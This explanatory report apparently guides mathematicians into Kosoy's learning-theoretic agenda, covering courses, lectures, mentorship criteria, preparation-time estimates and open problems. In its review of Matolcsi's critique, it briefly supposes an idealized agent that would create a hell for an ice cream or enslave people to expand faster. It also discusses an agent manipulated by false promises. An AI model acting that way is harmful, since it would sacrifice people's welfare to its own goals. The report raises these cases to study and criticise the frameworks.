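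One proposed remedy is to add hypotheses that limit the average loss from everything unrelated to the stove. Matolcsi asks what period the average should cover. If the period is fixed, every such hypothesis is false in a world with ever longer runs of good and bad luck. If it is the agent's whole life, the hypothesis has to change with the length of that life, which the definition of learnability doesn't allow. He gives the example of a stove that burns the agent for half its life and then turns things into gold. The agent can only test this by touching the stove for half its life.

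Kosoy first replied that an agent touches the stove because it is exploring, and that exploration often looks foolish to others, as early chemistry presumably did. Matolcsi answered that his agent had already learned about the stove, and that the weather shouldn't undo this. Kosoy then granted that a regret bound alone doesn't keep the agent away from the stove. But the natural algorithms that satisfy such bounds follow the best policy for some plausible hypothesis, so they would touch the stove only if doing so were best under a plausible hypothesis.

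She also looked for a stricter criterion, and considered requiring policies to remain optimal when a little noise is added to the hypothesis. But she soon realized that two hypotheses can both be true, one more detailed than the other, and that in general no policy is optimal for both. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove now and then, because it can never be certain that doing so has no benefits.

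Kosoy's defence is plausible for particular algorithms, but Matolcsi is right about what the theorems imply. The 2025 regret theorems don't resolve the disagreement, because they also compare the agent with a guaranteed worst case.

### His critical review

Matolcsi's other post, a mostly critical review, is for people deciding whether to study infra-Bayesianism. He complains that the theory has many definitions and conjectures but hardly any attractive properties proved for infra-Bayesian agents and not for AIXI. This was fair in early 2023, but it is less so now that several infra-Bayesian settings have regret bounds and one has a polynomial-time learner.

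His doubts about the theory's usefulness don't depend on how many theorems it has. He compares the first dangerous AI systems to Napoleon, who pursued goals and sometimes changed his mind when he learned something new, but wasn't close to an ideal reasoner. A better theory of ideal agents, he argues, wouldn't have helped Napoleon's teachers make him more peaceful. Kosoy accepts that real agents will at best approximate the ideal, but she expects the theory to give useful insights into them. Neither has much evidence about how close the approximation will be.

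Matolcsi is harshest on *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, an extension in which the agent assigns value to the computations that the universe runs. In its original form, no computation can have a negative value, so the agent would create a hell in exchange for an ice cream. Kosoy considers this a serious problem. Her best answer at the time was that in a finite universe a hell takes up room that the agent could use for something good. Matolcsi replied that the agent might still enslave people if this helped it expand faster, and he called the framework a failure. Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (April 2025) proposes a version without this restriction on values.

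He advises newcomers to choose a problem they care about and try to solve it their own way before they read Kosoy's solution. He regrets not spending at least a few weeks on this himself. He also warns mathematicians against choosing the theory just because it is the most mathematical approach to alignment, as he did. For people who mainly want to know how an agent can learn when none of its hypotheses is exactly true, he recommends spending less time on their own attempts, because he thinks infra-Bayesianism may offer them real insights.

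## The 2025 online course and the recorded lectures

In the summer of 2024, Gergely Szucs wrote a set of questions on learning theory for an AI safety workshop. By the end of the workshop, he and Alex Flint had decided to design a course that would teach the material needed to answer them. They realized the course would be quite long, so they ran a six-week trial online in March and April 2025.

Szucs, who has a doctorate in mathematics from Stanford and had worked with Kosoy for two years, gave the lectures, and Flint handled the logistics. Each week had a one-hour lecture, a one-hour discussion and a problem set meant to take about two hours, for a total of 24 hours. In their announcement, Gergely and Kōshin (Flint goes by Kōshin) listed seven topics:

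- the Cartesian framework for learning theory
- MDPs and POMDPs
- learnability
- sample complexity
- bandits
- VC dimension
- PAC learning

The Cartesian framework is presumably the model in which the agent and the environment are separate and exchange only actions and observations. The other topics are standard parts of learning theory.

The six hours of lectures cover seven topics, an average of about 51 minutes per topic. For comparison, a learning theory course at EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, spends four units on PAC learning and VC dimension alone, following chapters 3 to 6 of Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's book. Szucs probably had to leave out many proofs or move them into the problem sets.

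### Who took part

Applicants had to submit solutions to two entry questions, one fairly straightforward and one meant to be challenging. The organizers welcomed partial solutions and used the answers to choose people of similar ability and to set the difficulty of the course. They also wanted participants to commit, before the course began, to attending every session and, as far as possible, solving every problem set.

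The course cost $200. Using a grant from ARIA, the organizers planned to refund participants $25 for each week they attended and the remaining $50 when they completed the course.

The organizers reported "a very promising number of submissions" but gave no figure. There was already some demand for such training by the end of 2023, when ALTER had collected well over 100 responses from people interested in mathematical alignment, though signing up for a list takes much less effort than solving the entry questions.

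Neither the organizers nor the participants seem to have published how many people joined, how many finished or what they could do afterwards. Even a high completion rate would be weak evidence about mathematics majors in general, because the organizers selected the participants by their solutions, fitted the material to them and paid them back for attending.

### How much mathematics the course requires

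Szucs and Flint wrote that participants would need the dexterity of a university mathematics major, but mostly no prior knowledge of advanced branches. The entry questions are a partial test of this claim. One was about a "finite PONP", presumably a partially observable nondeterministic process. Szucs, who comments on LessWrong as Yegreg, confirmed that "finite" meant finitely many states.

He also clarified a definition of distinguishable states. A state's environment is the set of observation sequences compatible with that state, and the definition requires any two different states to have disjoint environments. One applicant admitted guessing the meaning from the word "distinguishable" and assuming something substantially different. Practice in reading definitions might have prevented this mistake, but more advanced mathematics would not have.

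A problem built on these definitions, though not one of the entry questions, shows how far elementary reasoning can go. Suppose a process has three states. At each step it shows a symbol and moves, with no probabilities attached to its choices:

- In state A, it shows 0 and moves to B.
- In state B, it shows 0 and moves to C.
- In state C, it shows 1 and moves to A, B or C.

Sequences from state A begin with 001, those from B with 01, and those from C with 1, so the states are distinguishable and two observations identify the starting state. The problem is to prove that for every process with finitely many distinguishable states, some fixed number of observations is always enough.

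1. Suppose two different states can both produce the same first N symbols. Follow one run from each state, and write down the pair of states the runs are in at the start and after each symbol. This gives N + 1 pairs.
2. The two runs are never in the same state at the same time. If they were, they could continue identically forever, and the starting states would share an infinite sequence.
3. With k states, there are k(k − 1) ordered pairs of different states. If N is at least k(k − 1), some pair must occur twice.
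4. Both runs could then repeat the stretch between the two occurrences forever, showing the same symbols each time. The starting states would again share an infinite sequence, which contradicts the definition. So k(k − 1) observations are always enough.

The proof shows that six observations are enough for three states, although this process needs only two. The result requires the number of states to be finite. Suppose there is a state for every whole number n, and the process started in state n shows n zeros and then only ones. These states are distinguishable, but N observations can't separate state N from state N + 1, because both begin with N zeros.

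The proof uses only contradiction and counting. A reader who knows some topology could instead use compactness to show that a suitable number exists, but couldn't find the number that way.

Adding probabilities makes the problem only slightly harder. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 in one state and 0.5 in another, and the state never changes. Every sequence is now possible from both states, so they are not distinguishable in the sense above. But an observer can still make a good guess by choosing the first state if more than 55 percent of the flips are heads, and the second otherwise. By Hoeffding's inequality, this guess is wrong with probability at most e^(−0.005n) after n flips, so 922 flips are enough to be right 99 percent of the time. The calculation needs only finite sums. Measure theory is needed for the stronger claim that, with probability 1, an observer who watches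 forever will eventually settle on the right state.

The designers' claim therefore seems right for the seven topics, but it does not extend to the longer programme they planned, which was meant to reach embedded agency and infra-Bayesianism. For example, the duality between credal sets and lower expectations depends on the Hahn–Banach theorems, which few people can reconstruct by dexterity alone.

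### What became available afterwards

When people asked for recordings before the course, Szucs said the organizers would probably record the lectures but might save the homework for future use. They ended up sharing both in *Lectures on statistical learning theory for alignment*, an October 2025 post that links to recordings of the lectures and homework discussions, and to the assignments and lecture notes. The organizers commented there that they had no plans for another round but wanted to hear from anyone who would take part in one.

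Someone studying alone can try an assignment and then watch other people work through it in the discussion recordings, but won't get feedback on gaps in their own proof. Szucs had also suggested a summer mentorship with Kosoy for deeper study, but the programme did not go ahead for lack of funding, according to a note added to *Gauging interest for a learning theoretic agenda mentorship*.

*The Iliad Intensive course materials* describes another course for mathematicians, physicists and theoretical computer scientists. The course is full-time, lasts a month and runs in person every second month. At 40 hours a week, it takes roughly 170 hours, or seven times as long as the 2025 course. Its materials include self-contained notes and exercises with solutions. It does not replace a course on Kosoy's agenda, though, since its subjects include data attribution and singular learning theory, the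 subject of Watanabe's book in the bonus section of her list.

### Kosoy's lectures for her MATS scholars

Kosoy recorded an earlier set of lectures with the scholars she mentored at MATS in winter 2024. *Video lectures on the learning-theoretic agenda*, posted in October 2024, contains 24 titles. They fall roughly into these groups:

| Subject | Lectures |
|---|---|
| Problems that motivate the agenda | Agents and AIXI; hidden rewards and the problem of privilege; compositionality; nonrealizability |
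| Irreversible mistakes | Three lectures on traps, the last also covering frequentist guarantees |
| Goals and rewards | Hidden rewards; Kosoy's agency measure ADAM; instrumental reward functions |
| Learning by acting | General reinforcement learning; learnability |
| Infra-Bayesian theory | Infra-Bayesianism; infra-bandits; ultradistributions and semi-environments |
| Predictors, as in Newcomb's problem | Newcombian problems; their formalization; two lectures involving pseudocausality |
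| Several agents | Game theory and learning theory; two lectures on infra-Bayesian haggling; anytime algorithms |
| Limited computation | Bounded inductive rationality |

Much of this is hard to find in textbooks. An *anytime algorithm*, for example, doesn't need its running time specified in advance. The simple two-coin policy that tries each coin √n times in a game of n flips is not an anytime algorithm, because it uses n to set the length of the trial.

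There is a standard way to turn such a policy into an anytime algorithm. The agent plays as if the game lasted one step, then starts again as if it lasted two, then four, and so on. Suppose the original policy's regret over n steps is at most c√n. After T steps, the current block is at most T steps long, and each earlier block was half as long as the next. The total regret is therefore at most

c√T · (1 + 1/√2 + 1/2 + …) ≈ 3.4 · c√T

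The agent's regret is at most about 3.4 times the bound for a known length, and it still grows only with the square root of T. This is less straightforward with several agents, because when one restarts, it also changes the environment that the others are learning about.

The lectures on Newcomb's problem and haggling go well beyond the course, which stops before infra-Bayesianism. The two series overlap mainly on learnability and bandits. A newcomer could watch Kosoy's first four lectures to see which problems the theory is meant to solve, take the course, and then watch the other twenty. This order seems better than watching all 24 first, since infra-bandits are hard to appreciate without knowing ordinary bandits.

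Kosoy apologized for the lectures' poor audio quality. Some of their vocabulary differs from that of later texts. Her lecture on "ultradistributions" seems to cover objects that *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, by Gelb, calls by names beginning with "supra-", so it is easier to follow after reading Gelb. The lectures also predate the 2025 papers on regret bounds for imprecise bandits and robust decision making.

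The main omissions Kosoy mentions are metacognitive agents and infra-Bayesian physicalism. Her reading list includes an older talk on metacognitive agents but no recording on physicalism.

### What remains on the reading list

The course concentrates on a few fields. Its 24 hours would allow only about half an hour for each of the roughly 50 chapters that Kosoy flags in the *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list*, even if it covered nothing else. The table compares the course's seven topics and the titles of Kosoy's lectures with the fields on the list.

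| Field on the list | 2025 course | Kosoy's lectures | Main reading still to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity, lambda calculus, tree automata | No topic | No lecture | All of it |
| Functional analysis | No topic | No lecture | All of it |
| Probability | Only what the topics need | No lecture | Measure theory, martingales, Markov chains |
| Information theory | No topic | No lecture | Entropy and relative entropy |
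| Game theory | No topic | Four on several agents | Equilibria and zero-sum games |
| Category theory | No topic | No lecture | All of it |
| Markov decision processes | MDPs and POMDPs | General reinforcement learning | Optimality criteria, bias |
| Learning from examples | PAC learning, VC dimension, sample complexity | No lecture | Online learning, learning automata by experiment |
| Bandits | One topic | Infra-bandits | Adversarial and linear bandits |
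| AIXI | No topic | One on AIXI, one on ADAM | Solomonoff's prior, Leike's results |
| Reinforcement learning theory | Learnability | Learnability, three on traps | UCRL2, bias span, decision-estimation coefficient |
| Agent foundations | The Cartesian framework | Most of the lectures | Metacognitive agents, physicalism |

The course is strongest on learning from examples, where it covers much of Part I of *Understanding Machine Learning*. It does not cover online learning, so a natural next step is chapter 21 of the same book, which requires little beyond the course material.

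Functional analysis is a bigger gap. Someone could finish the course, watch Kosoy's lectures and understand why an agent should prepare for the worst distribution in a credal set, but still be unable to prove that a worst distribution exists. A participant who knows functional analysis from a mathematics degree could start the infra-Bayesian papers much sooner, after some reading on regret bounds.

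Most of the preparation for metacognitive agents is in fields that neither the course nor Kosoy's lectures cover. A reader who wants to work on that branch gets relatively little from the recordings beyond the lecture on compositionality and the general theory of learning, and should go to the books almost immediately.

There is some teaching on AIXI elsewhere. In November 2025, the University of Sydney's *Mathematical Science of AI Safety* programme held a session on Solomonoff induction with Cole Wyeth. The programme is meant for mathematicians who want to contribute to AI safety but lack a clear entry point, and its organizers say there are many of them.

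## What mentors require and how long preparation takes

Kosoy doesn't expect the people she mentors to have finished her reading list, but she expects them to have proved something new. She set out her conditions on 16 February 2025 in *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme* (Kosoy, 2025), for a summer programme that never ran because it lacked funding. On 14 January 2026 she repeated them almost word for word for people who wanted to work with her that year through PIBBSS, which runs a summer fellowship in AI safety research. Both dates come from links in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*.

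| What Kosoy asks for | How much it counts |
|---|---|
| Serious interest in alignment, at least as a possible long-term career | Necessary |
| A strong background in mathematics | Necessary |
| Research experience, including non-trivial original theorems | Necessary |
| Academic writing, ideally a publication, preprint or comparable work | Highly desirable |
| Familiarity with the fields on the reading list | A bonus |
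| Official credentials | Not required, though the typical applicant is a doctoral student or postdoc |

ALTER's 2022 advertisement for a researcher to work on the agenda also asked for original theorems. Kosoy hadn't yet published the reading list.

Applicants must have proved something new, while knowing the material on the reading list is a bonus. A good theorem in knot theory meets the requirement even if the applicant knows nothing about bandits, but a year spent studying the list does not meet it without a new result. These priorities make sense for a three-month programme. Kosoy planned to teach from the reading list and her recorded lectures during the programme, so participants could learn the fields as they went, but three months is probably too short to teach someone to do research from nothing.

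She doesn't say how original or how difficult a theorem must be. Textbook exercises presumably don't count, since somebody has already proved the results. A new lemma in a master's thesis or a preprint that no journal has accepted might count.

### Applying

The 2025 programme would have taken two to four people. Kosoy planned to send applicants a test with several mathematics problems in early April, with solutions due on 1 May. Participants would have received a stipend, a weekly video call with her and a two-week workshop in Israel or Europe. PIBBSS may also apply its own criteria, which mentors do not control.

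Interest in 2025 was modest, and Kosoy asked readers what had held them back. One had put off deciding until after the 2025 online course, which ran through the week of 21 April. Anyone who waited until it ended to start the test would have had only about a week left. Vinayak Pathak, presumably Kosoy's coauthor on the 2026 robust bandits paper, said that applying takes real time and asked to see the list of projects first. Kosoy then added examples.

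Mentored places are also unreliable. One programme lost its funding, and in 2023 Kosoy indefinitely postponed a planned internship in Israel because of the war. A newcomer who waits to feel fully prepared may miss the only opening that year, so it seems better to apply once they meet the necessary conditions.

### A first project

The 2025 programme was scheduled to run for 13 weeks, from about 31 May to 31 August. Each participant would choose a topic from Kosoy's list and work on it alone or in a group. The typical project explains an idea already in the agenda in more detail, or more rigorously, than any existing text. It ends in a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical alignment research, and may include proofs of some basic results needed for further work. The 2026 fellowship offered the same kind of project.

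The example topics differ a good deal in what they require:

| Topic | Background that helps most |
|---|---|
| Metacognitive agents, string machines | Theoretical computer science |
| Generalized string diagrams for credal sets | Category theory, convex sets |
| Learnability of credal set decision rules, ambidistributions | Analysis, probability |
| Selection theorems from algorithmic information theory | Computability, Kolmogorov complexity |
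| Selection theorems from strong influence | Probably probability and learning theory |
| Compositional control theory | Markov decision processes |
| Infinitary bridge transform | Infra-Bayesian physicalism |

The matches in the right-hand column are informal, since Kosoy doesn't say what background each topic needs. A *selection theorem* is a proof that any system which passes a certain test must have a certain property of agents, such as a goal. The *bridge transform* is the operation used in infra-Bayesian physicalism to work out which computations the universe is running.

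A small case shows how someone might begin on credal set decision rules. Maximin values a credal set by its worst member. One could instead give some weight to the best member. Suppose a coin pays 1 on heads, its bias lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6 and may change before every flip, and the agent has to flip it. A rule that gives weight w to the best case values each flip at

(1 − w) × 0.3 + w × 0.6 = 0.3 + 0.3w

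If the bias is always 0.3, every policy earns 0.3 per flip on average and stays 0.3w below the benchmark forever. So for any w above 0, no policy has vanishing regret against this benchmark, while maximin has zero regret. This argument takes only a few lines. A project would have to go further and say what learning should mean for other rules, find a definition that some of them satisfy, or prove that none can.

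The entry requirement is therefore higher than the first project needs, since someone could explain an existing idea well without having proved a new theorem. Kosoy seems to be looking for future colleagues. She told the 2025 applicants that outstanding participants would be prime candidates for later grants and positions, and in 2026 she mentioned a possible paid fellowship at CORAL, depending on funding.

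Explanations can also take much longer than planned. Diffractor and Kosoy recount that Appel's part in infra-Bayesianism began as a short write-up of Kosoy's ideas and turned into five months of work.

### A finished example

David Matolcsi wrote *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* as a MATS scholar to explain the part of infra-Bayesianism he understood most deeply. The classical half draws mainly on Lattimore and Szepesvári's *Bandit Algorithms*, and the infra-Bayesian theorems come from Kosoy's writings. Matolcsi kept a proof in the main text if it helped the reader's understanding and moved other short proofs to an appendix. He added his own examples to test how far the infra-Bayesian guarantees extend.

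An example from the classical half shows the level of the work. Low regret in a class of environments doesn't stop an agent from behaving badly outside it, and Matolcsi describes how even a Bayes-optimal agent can go wrong. The agent notices a Morse code message in its observations, which promises a long run of good observations if the agent keeps taking an action that lowers its reward until a certain turn. The agent obeys and gets nothing, and then a new message appears with an apology and a bigger promise.

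With simple numbers, we can work out how long the agent keeps obeying:

1. The costly action loses 1 per step. Message k arrives at step 2ᵏ and asks the agent to take the costly action for the next 2ᵏ steps. In return, it promises to save the agent 4 per step for another 2ᵏ steps after that.
2. Hypothesis k says that promise k is the first one that will be kept, and it has prior weight 2⁻ᵏ. When message k arrives, the broken promises have refuted all earlier hypotheses. The remaining weights are 2⁻ᵏ, half of that, a quarter of that, and so on, so hypothesis k has probability one half.
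3. Write t for 2ᵏ and γ for the discount per step. Obeying costs 1 per step now and gains ½ × 4 = 2 per step on average, t steps later. It is worthwhile if 2γᵗ > 1.
4. For γ = 0.999, the condition holds at t = 512, where γᵗ is about 0.60, and fails at t = 1,024, where it is about 0.36. The agent obeys every message up to the one at step 512, and so takes the costly action until step 1,024.

An agent with this discount has an expected lifespan of 1,000 steps, so it wastes more than that on false promises. Making the agent more patient doesn't help, because a larger γ makes it obey for proportionally longer. In this version, the costly action always takes up at least about half of the agent's discounted life.

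None of the hypotheses contains a trap, since each promise affects only finitely many steps, and the class is learnable. The class does not include the environment that makes false promises forever. Matolcsi grants that the prior is contrived and asks whether Solomonoff's prior could fail similarly. The example requires only Bayes' rule and geometric sums, yet it shows that a natural hope is false. A newcomer can aim for this kind of work in a first project.

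### How long it took the people who did it

The public record on preparation times is thin.

| Person | Earlier field | Time on record | First public output in the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szucs | Mathematics, with a doctorate from Stanford | About two years with Kosoy by early 2025 | Apparently a post from a MATS research sprint, February 2023 |
| Matolcsi | Pure mathematics | About three and a half months | Two posts, February 2023 |
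| Gelb | Unclear | Unclear | A five-part introduction, May to December 2025 |
| Gabor | Unclear | Unclear | A write-up of infra-Bayesian haggling |
| Pathak | Unclear | Unclear | A paper on robust bandits with Kosoy, 2026 |

Only Matolcsi's case has a field, a duration and an output that fit together. Gergely and Kōshin give Szucs's degree and his two years with Kosoy, which puts his start around the beginning of 2023. His sprint post must have come soon after that, but a sprint is a short exercise, so the post is weak evidence of when he could work independently. The dates of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* show how long Gelb took to publish the series, but not how long she had studied beforehand.

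If Pathak is the commenter from February 2025, he went from asking what the projects were to co-writing a paper with new theorems by the following year. This would be the fastest known route to new results, though he may already have known much of the mathematics, and he worked with the agenda's founder.

All this evidence over-represents people for whom things went well. Kosoy chose which pieces by her winter 2022 MATS scholars to show later applicants, and linked to three. One scholar from that cohort went on to a long-term position in the agenda. Nobody seems to have published how many scholars began, or how many left without a finished post. Matolcsi's account partly offsets the bias, since he ended up sceptical and wrote about it at length, but he too finished his project and arrived as a trained mathematician. We can't tell from these cases how long a graduate without research experience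 would need to prepare.

### An estimate in hours

Nobody has published hours of preparation by specialty, so the figures below are this report's own estimates. They show roughly how the total depends on what one already knows, and are too rough to use for scheduling.

The estimate begins with lectures. Kanade (2023) expected about 20 hours of lectures for an Oxford course on computational learning theory. Of the 19 scheduled lectures, 12 cover subjects that the agenda's papers use, including PAC learning, VC dimension, cryptographic hardness, learning automata by queries, mistake bounds and regret. The other seven, on subjects such as boosting and Rademacher complexity, can wait, which leaves 12 lecture hours for learning theory. For each of the other fields, the estimate assumes one course of 20 lecture hours and subtracts what a person with a given background probably knows.

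| Lecture hours missing | Probabilist or analyst | Theoretical computer scientist | Algebraist or topologist | Mathematics graduate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure theory and martingales | 5 | 15 | 10 | 20 |
| Functional and convex analysis | 5 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Learning theory | 12 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Bandits and Markov decision processes | 20 | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 42 | 54 | 52 | 72 |

Lectures take less time than the rest of the work. The 2025 online course planned three hours of discussion and problems for every hour of lectures, or four hours in total. European universities' credit systems often allot around 180 hours to a course. With 20 hours of lectures, that is 9 hours per lecture hour, which is probably too high because a course of that size usually has more lectures.

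The agenda's own texts need perhaps another 40 hours. At eight times the forum's estimate of 103 minutes, Gelb's sequence takes about 14 hours, which leaves 26 for one of the papers on regret bounds. For a probabilist or analyst, the low figure is then

42 × 4 + 40 = 208 hours

and the high figure is

42 × 9 + 40 = 418 hours

The same calculation for the others, with 30 hours of study a week, gives:

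| Background | Hours to follow the infra-Bayesian papers | Weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilist or analyst | 210–420 | 7–14 |
| Algebraist or topologist | 250–510 | 8–17 |
| Theoretical computer scientist | 260–530 | 9–18 |
| Mathematics graduate without research | 330–690 | 11–23 |

The difference between the middle two rows is far too small to mean anything. The uncertainty about hours per lecture matters more than the differences between the specialties.

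The choice of branch can matter more than either. The metacognitive agents branch requires complexity theory (20 lecture hours), automata, lambda calculus and categories (20), learning theory (12) and the basics of Markov decision processes (5). A probabilist may lack all 57 hours. A theoretical computer scientist may lack only 19: 10 of mostly category theory, 4 of learning theory and 5 on decision processes. Including 40 hours for the agenda's texts, total study time comes to 120–210 hours for the computer scientist and 270–550 for the probabilist. A computer scientist who begins with metacognitive agents could be reading the relevant papers in less than half the time needed to reach the infra-Bayesian ones.

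Reading everything first takes much longer. Kanade's lecture notes have ten chapters for the 19 lectures, so a chapter takes about two lecture hours, or 8 to 18 hours of work. At that rate, the roughly 50 chapters that Kosoy flags would take 400 to 900 hours, excluding the five books without flagged chapters and all the research papers. Kanade also tells students to skip any reading they struggle with and return to it only once they understand the lecture. This advice seems right for the reading list as well.

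These hours only prepare someone to follow a paper, which means checking its proofs and explaining why each assumption is there. Writing an exposition requires finding out where the existing account is vague, and that takes a project. A thirteen-week project at 40 hours a week adds 520 hours, so an algebraist needs 770 to 1,030 hours in total.

Matolcsi's case suggests that this total is too high. He learned the theory and wrote two long posts in three and a half months, which is about 600 hours at 40 hours a week, though his actual hours aren't public. He probably needed less time because he wrote about one part of the theory and didn't have to complete every field before starting. People who learn only the mathematics their topic requires, while they work on it, probably save a few hundred hours.

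Such a table can't cover learning to prove new results. Everyone whose background is known had research training before starting, and that training usually takes years. A graduate without it will find the 330 to 690 hours of study easier than learning to do research. The organizers of a 2023 contact list for mathematical alignment thought people usually enter through a doctorate, or perhaps a master's degree or a programme like MATS. Someone who can't take any of these routes needs a problem small enough to solve alone.

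### Starting from a problem

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) presents eight such open problems to mathematicians who have never worked on AI safety. The problems are in logic, probability, algebra and analysis, and are arranged by field so that readers can find their own. Levine advises readers to choose a problem from a field they already know well and to begin by proving something nontrivial about its simplest case. He suggests a first case for most of the problems. For example, a problem about whether a neural network's geometry forces it to use a readable algorithm begins with addition modulo 5 and nine hidden neurons.

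None of the eight comes from Kosoy's agenda, but one is close to her interests. It builds on Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt's theorem that an agent's choices can reveal its model of the world if the agent does well under many changes to its environment and we know its goal. Levine illustrates the idea with an agent that chooses between two treatments while somebody else controls a hidden variable.

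Suppose treatment A always cures 60 percent of patients. Treatment B cures 90 percent if the variable is 1 and an unknown share q if it is 0. We set the variable to 1 with probability α, tell the agent α, and raise it slowly. If the agent switches from A to B at α = 0.5, it must consider the treatments equally good there:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × q = 0.6

so the agent believes that q = 0.3. Now let the agent be slightly careless, and accept up to 3 percentage points fewer cures than the best choice would give. With q = 0.3, the treatments differ by 0.6α − 0.3, so the agent may switch anywhere between α = 0.45 and α = 0.55. Solving the equation at those two points gives q = 0.35 and q = 0.23. A small amount of carelessness has turned an exact answer into a wide range.

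Levine's open problem is to determine how many experiments are needed if each shows only a single action, sampled from the agent's policy. A probabilist could start on the treatment example in an afternoon, and would soon want Hoeffding's inequality and sample complexity. Working on the problem shows readers which theory to learn. It also helps them work towards the condition that Kosoy calls necessary, since solving even a modest case would produce an original theorem.

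Matolcsi's advice to attempt a problem before reading Kosoy's solution also supports this approach. People who have tried to solve a problem can better judge whether someone else's definition is the right one.

Critics doubt that the problems are ready. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 forum thread about academics who fear for their jobs and are joining AI companies, one commenter argues that many problems in agent foundations are ill-defined or too hard. Theorems about arbitrary programs are hard to prove because programs vary so much, and fields such as computability theory advance by working where there is more structure. Other problems concern things that don't exist, such as what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. Before anyone can prove a theorem about these, someone has to decide what properties they should have, which takes philosophy. A working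 mathematician in the thread agreed.

Another commenter there asked whether the old strategy of attracting mathematicians with neat little problems had ever accomplished anything. MIRI had tried to divide alignment into such problems in the early 2010s. Nobody in the discussion named anyone who came for a puzzle and stayed to do useful work. Levine replied by announcing his collection, which was too new to have a track record. One participant thinks it isn't feasible to point people at the parts of the problem that matter.

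Another risk is rediscovering something already known, as Appel and Kosoy did with parts of imprecise probability. They still produced a new theory, but a beginner may produce only a worse version of introductory textbook material. Some of Kosoy's topics can't serve as starting points at all. For example, working out a simple case of the infinitary bridge transform requires knowing what the ordinary bridge transform does.

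These objections are strongest against choosing an arbitrary famous problem, and weaker against choosing one with a precise statement that the reader can already follow, or could after one more course. An algebraist might start with string machines and a theoretical computer scientist with metacognitive agents, and both could study the prerequisites for whatever they get stuck on. This approach will leave gaps in their knowledge, and it doesn't ensure that the chosen problem matters for alignment. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* is worth reading before choosing a problem, to help judge whether it does.

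### Whether AI systems shorten the preparation

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure whether AI systems help people learn research mathematics faster. The evidence is anecdotal, and most of it concerns doing mathematics rather than learning it. One computer science graduate reports that going through lecture slides and asking an AI system about anything unclear worked quite well, but the graduate was preparing for undergraduate exams.

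Levine says he had Claude Opus 4 read about 100 AI safety papers, summarize their results and techniques, and draft each section from his outline. He then edited the drafts extensively. In July 2026, another model, Fable, produced about 200 pages of open problems in one night. Levine asked a third model, Sol, to check whether the problems were open, well-posed and relevant to safety, and he started his public collection with those that passed.

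During this check, Sol found a gap in the published proof of a theorem by Andrew Critch about programs that cooperate after reading each other's source code. Sol proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis, and others have since verified a version of the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

A tool that can find such a gap might help someone studying alone, who otherwise gets no comments on their proofs. But Levine could judge the models' output. The same tool may mislead a beginner who can't tell a real gap from an invented one. Beginners who ask for solutions too early also lose the practice the exercises were meant to provide.

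Lean gives more reliable feedback because it doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Mario Brčić maintains a collection of Lean proofs on AI safety, which also includes verdicts on solutions to Levine's problems. But Lean can't check whether a theorem expresses what its author meant. Levine gives the example of a tool that produces a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician wanted. This is a serious limitation in the learning-theoretic agenda, where so much depends on choosing the right definition.

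AI systems may also make the entry requirement a less reliable test of ability. According to *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, academics are alarmed by daily reports of amateurs proving major theorems by asking a chatbot. A commenter replies that the big breakthroughs have so far come from strong professionals using the same systems. If even part of this is true, an original theorem is weaker evidence of its author's ability than it was in 2022, and so is a take-home mathematics test. Mentors may come to rely more on conversation, where a candidate has to explain why a definition is right and what would fail without it.
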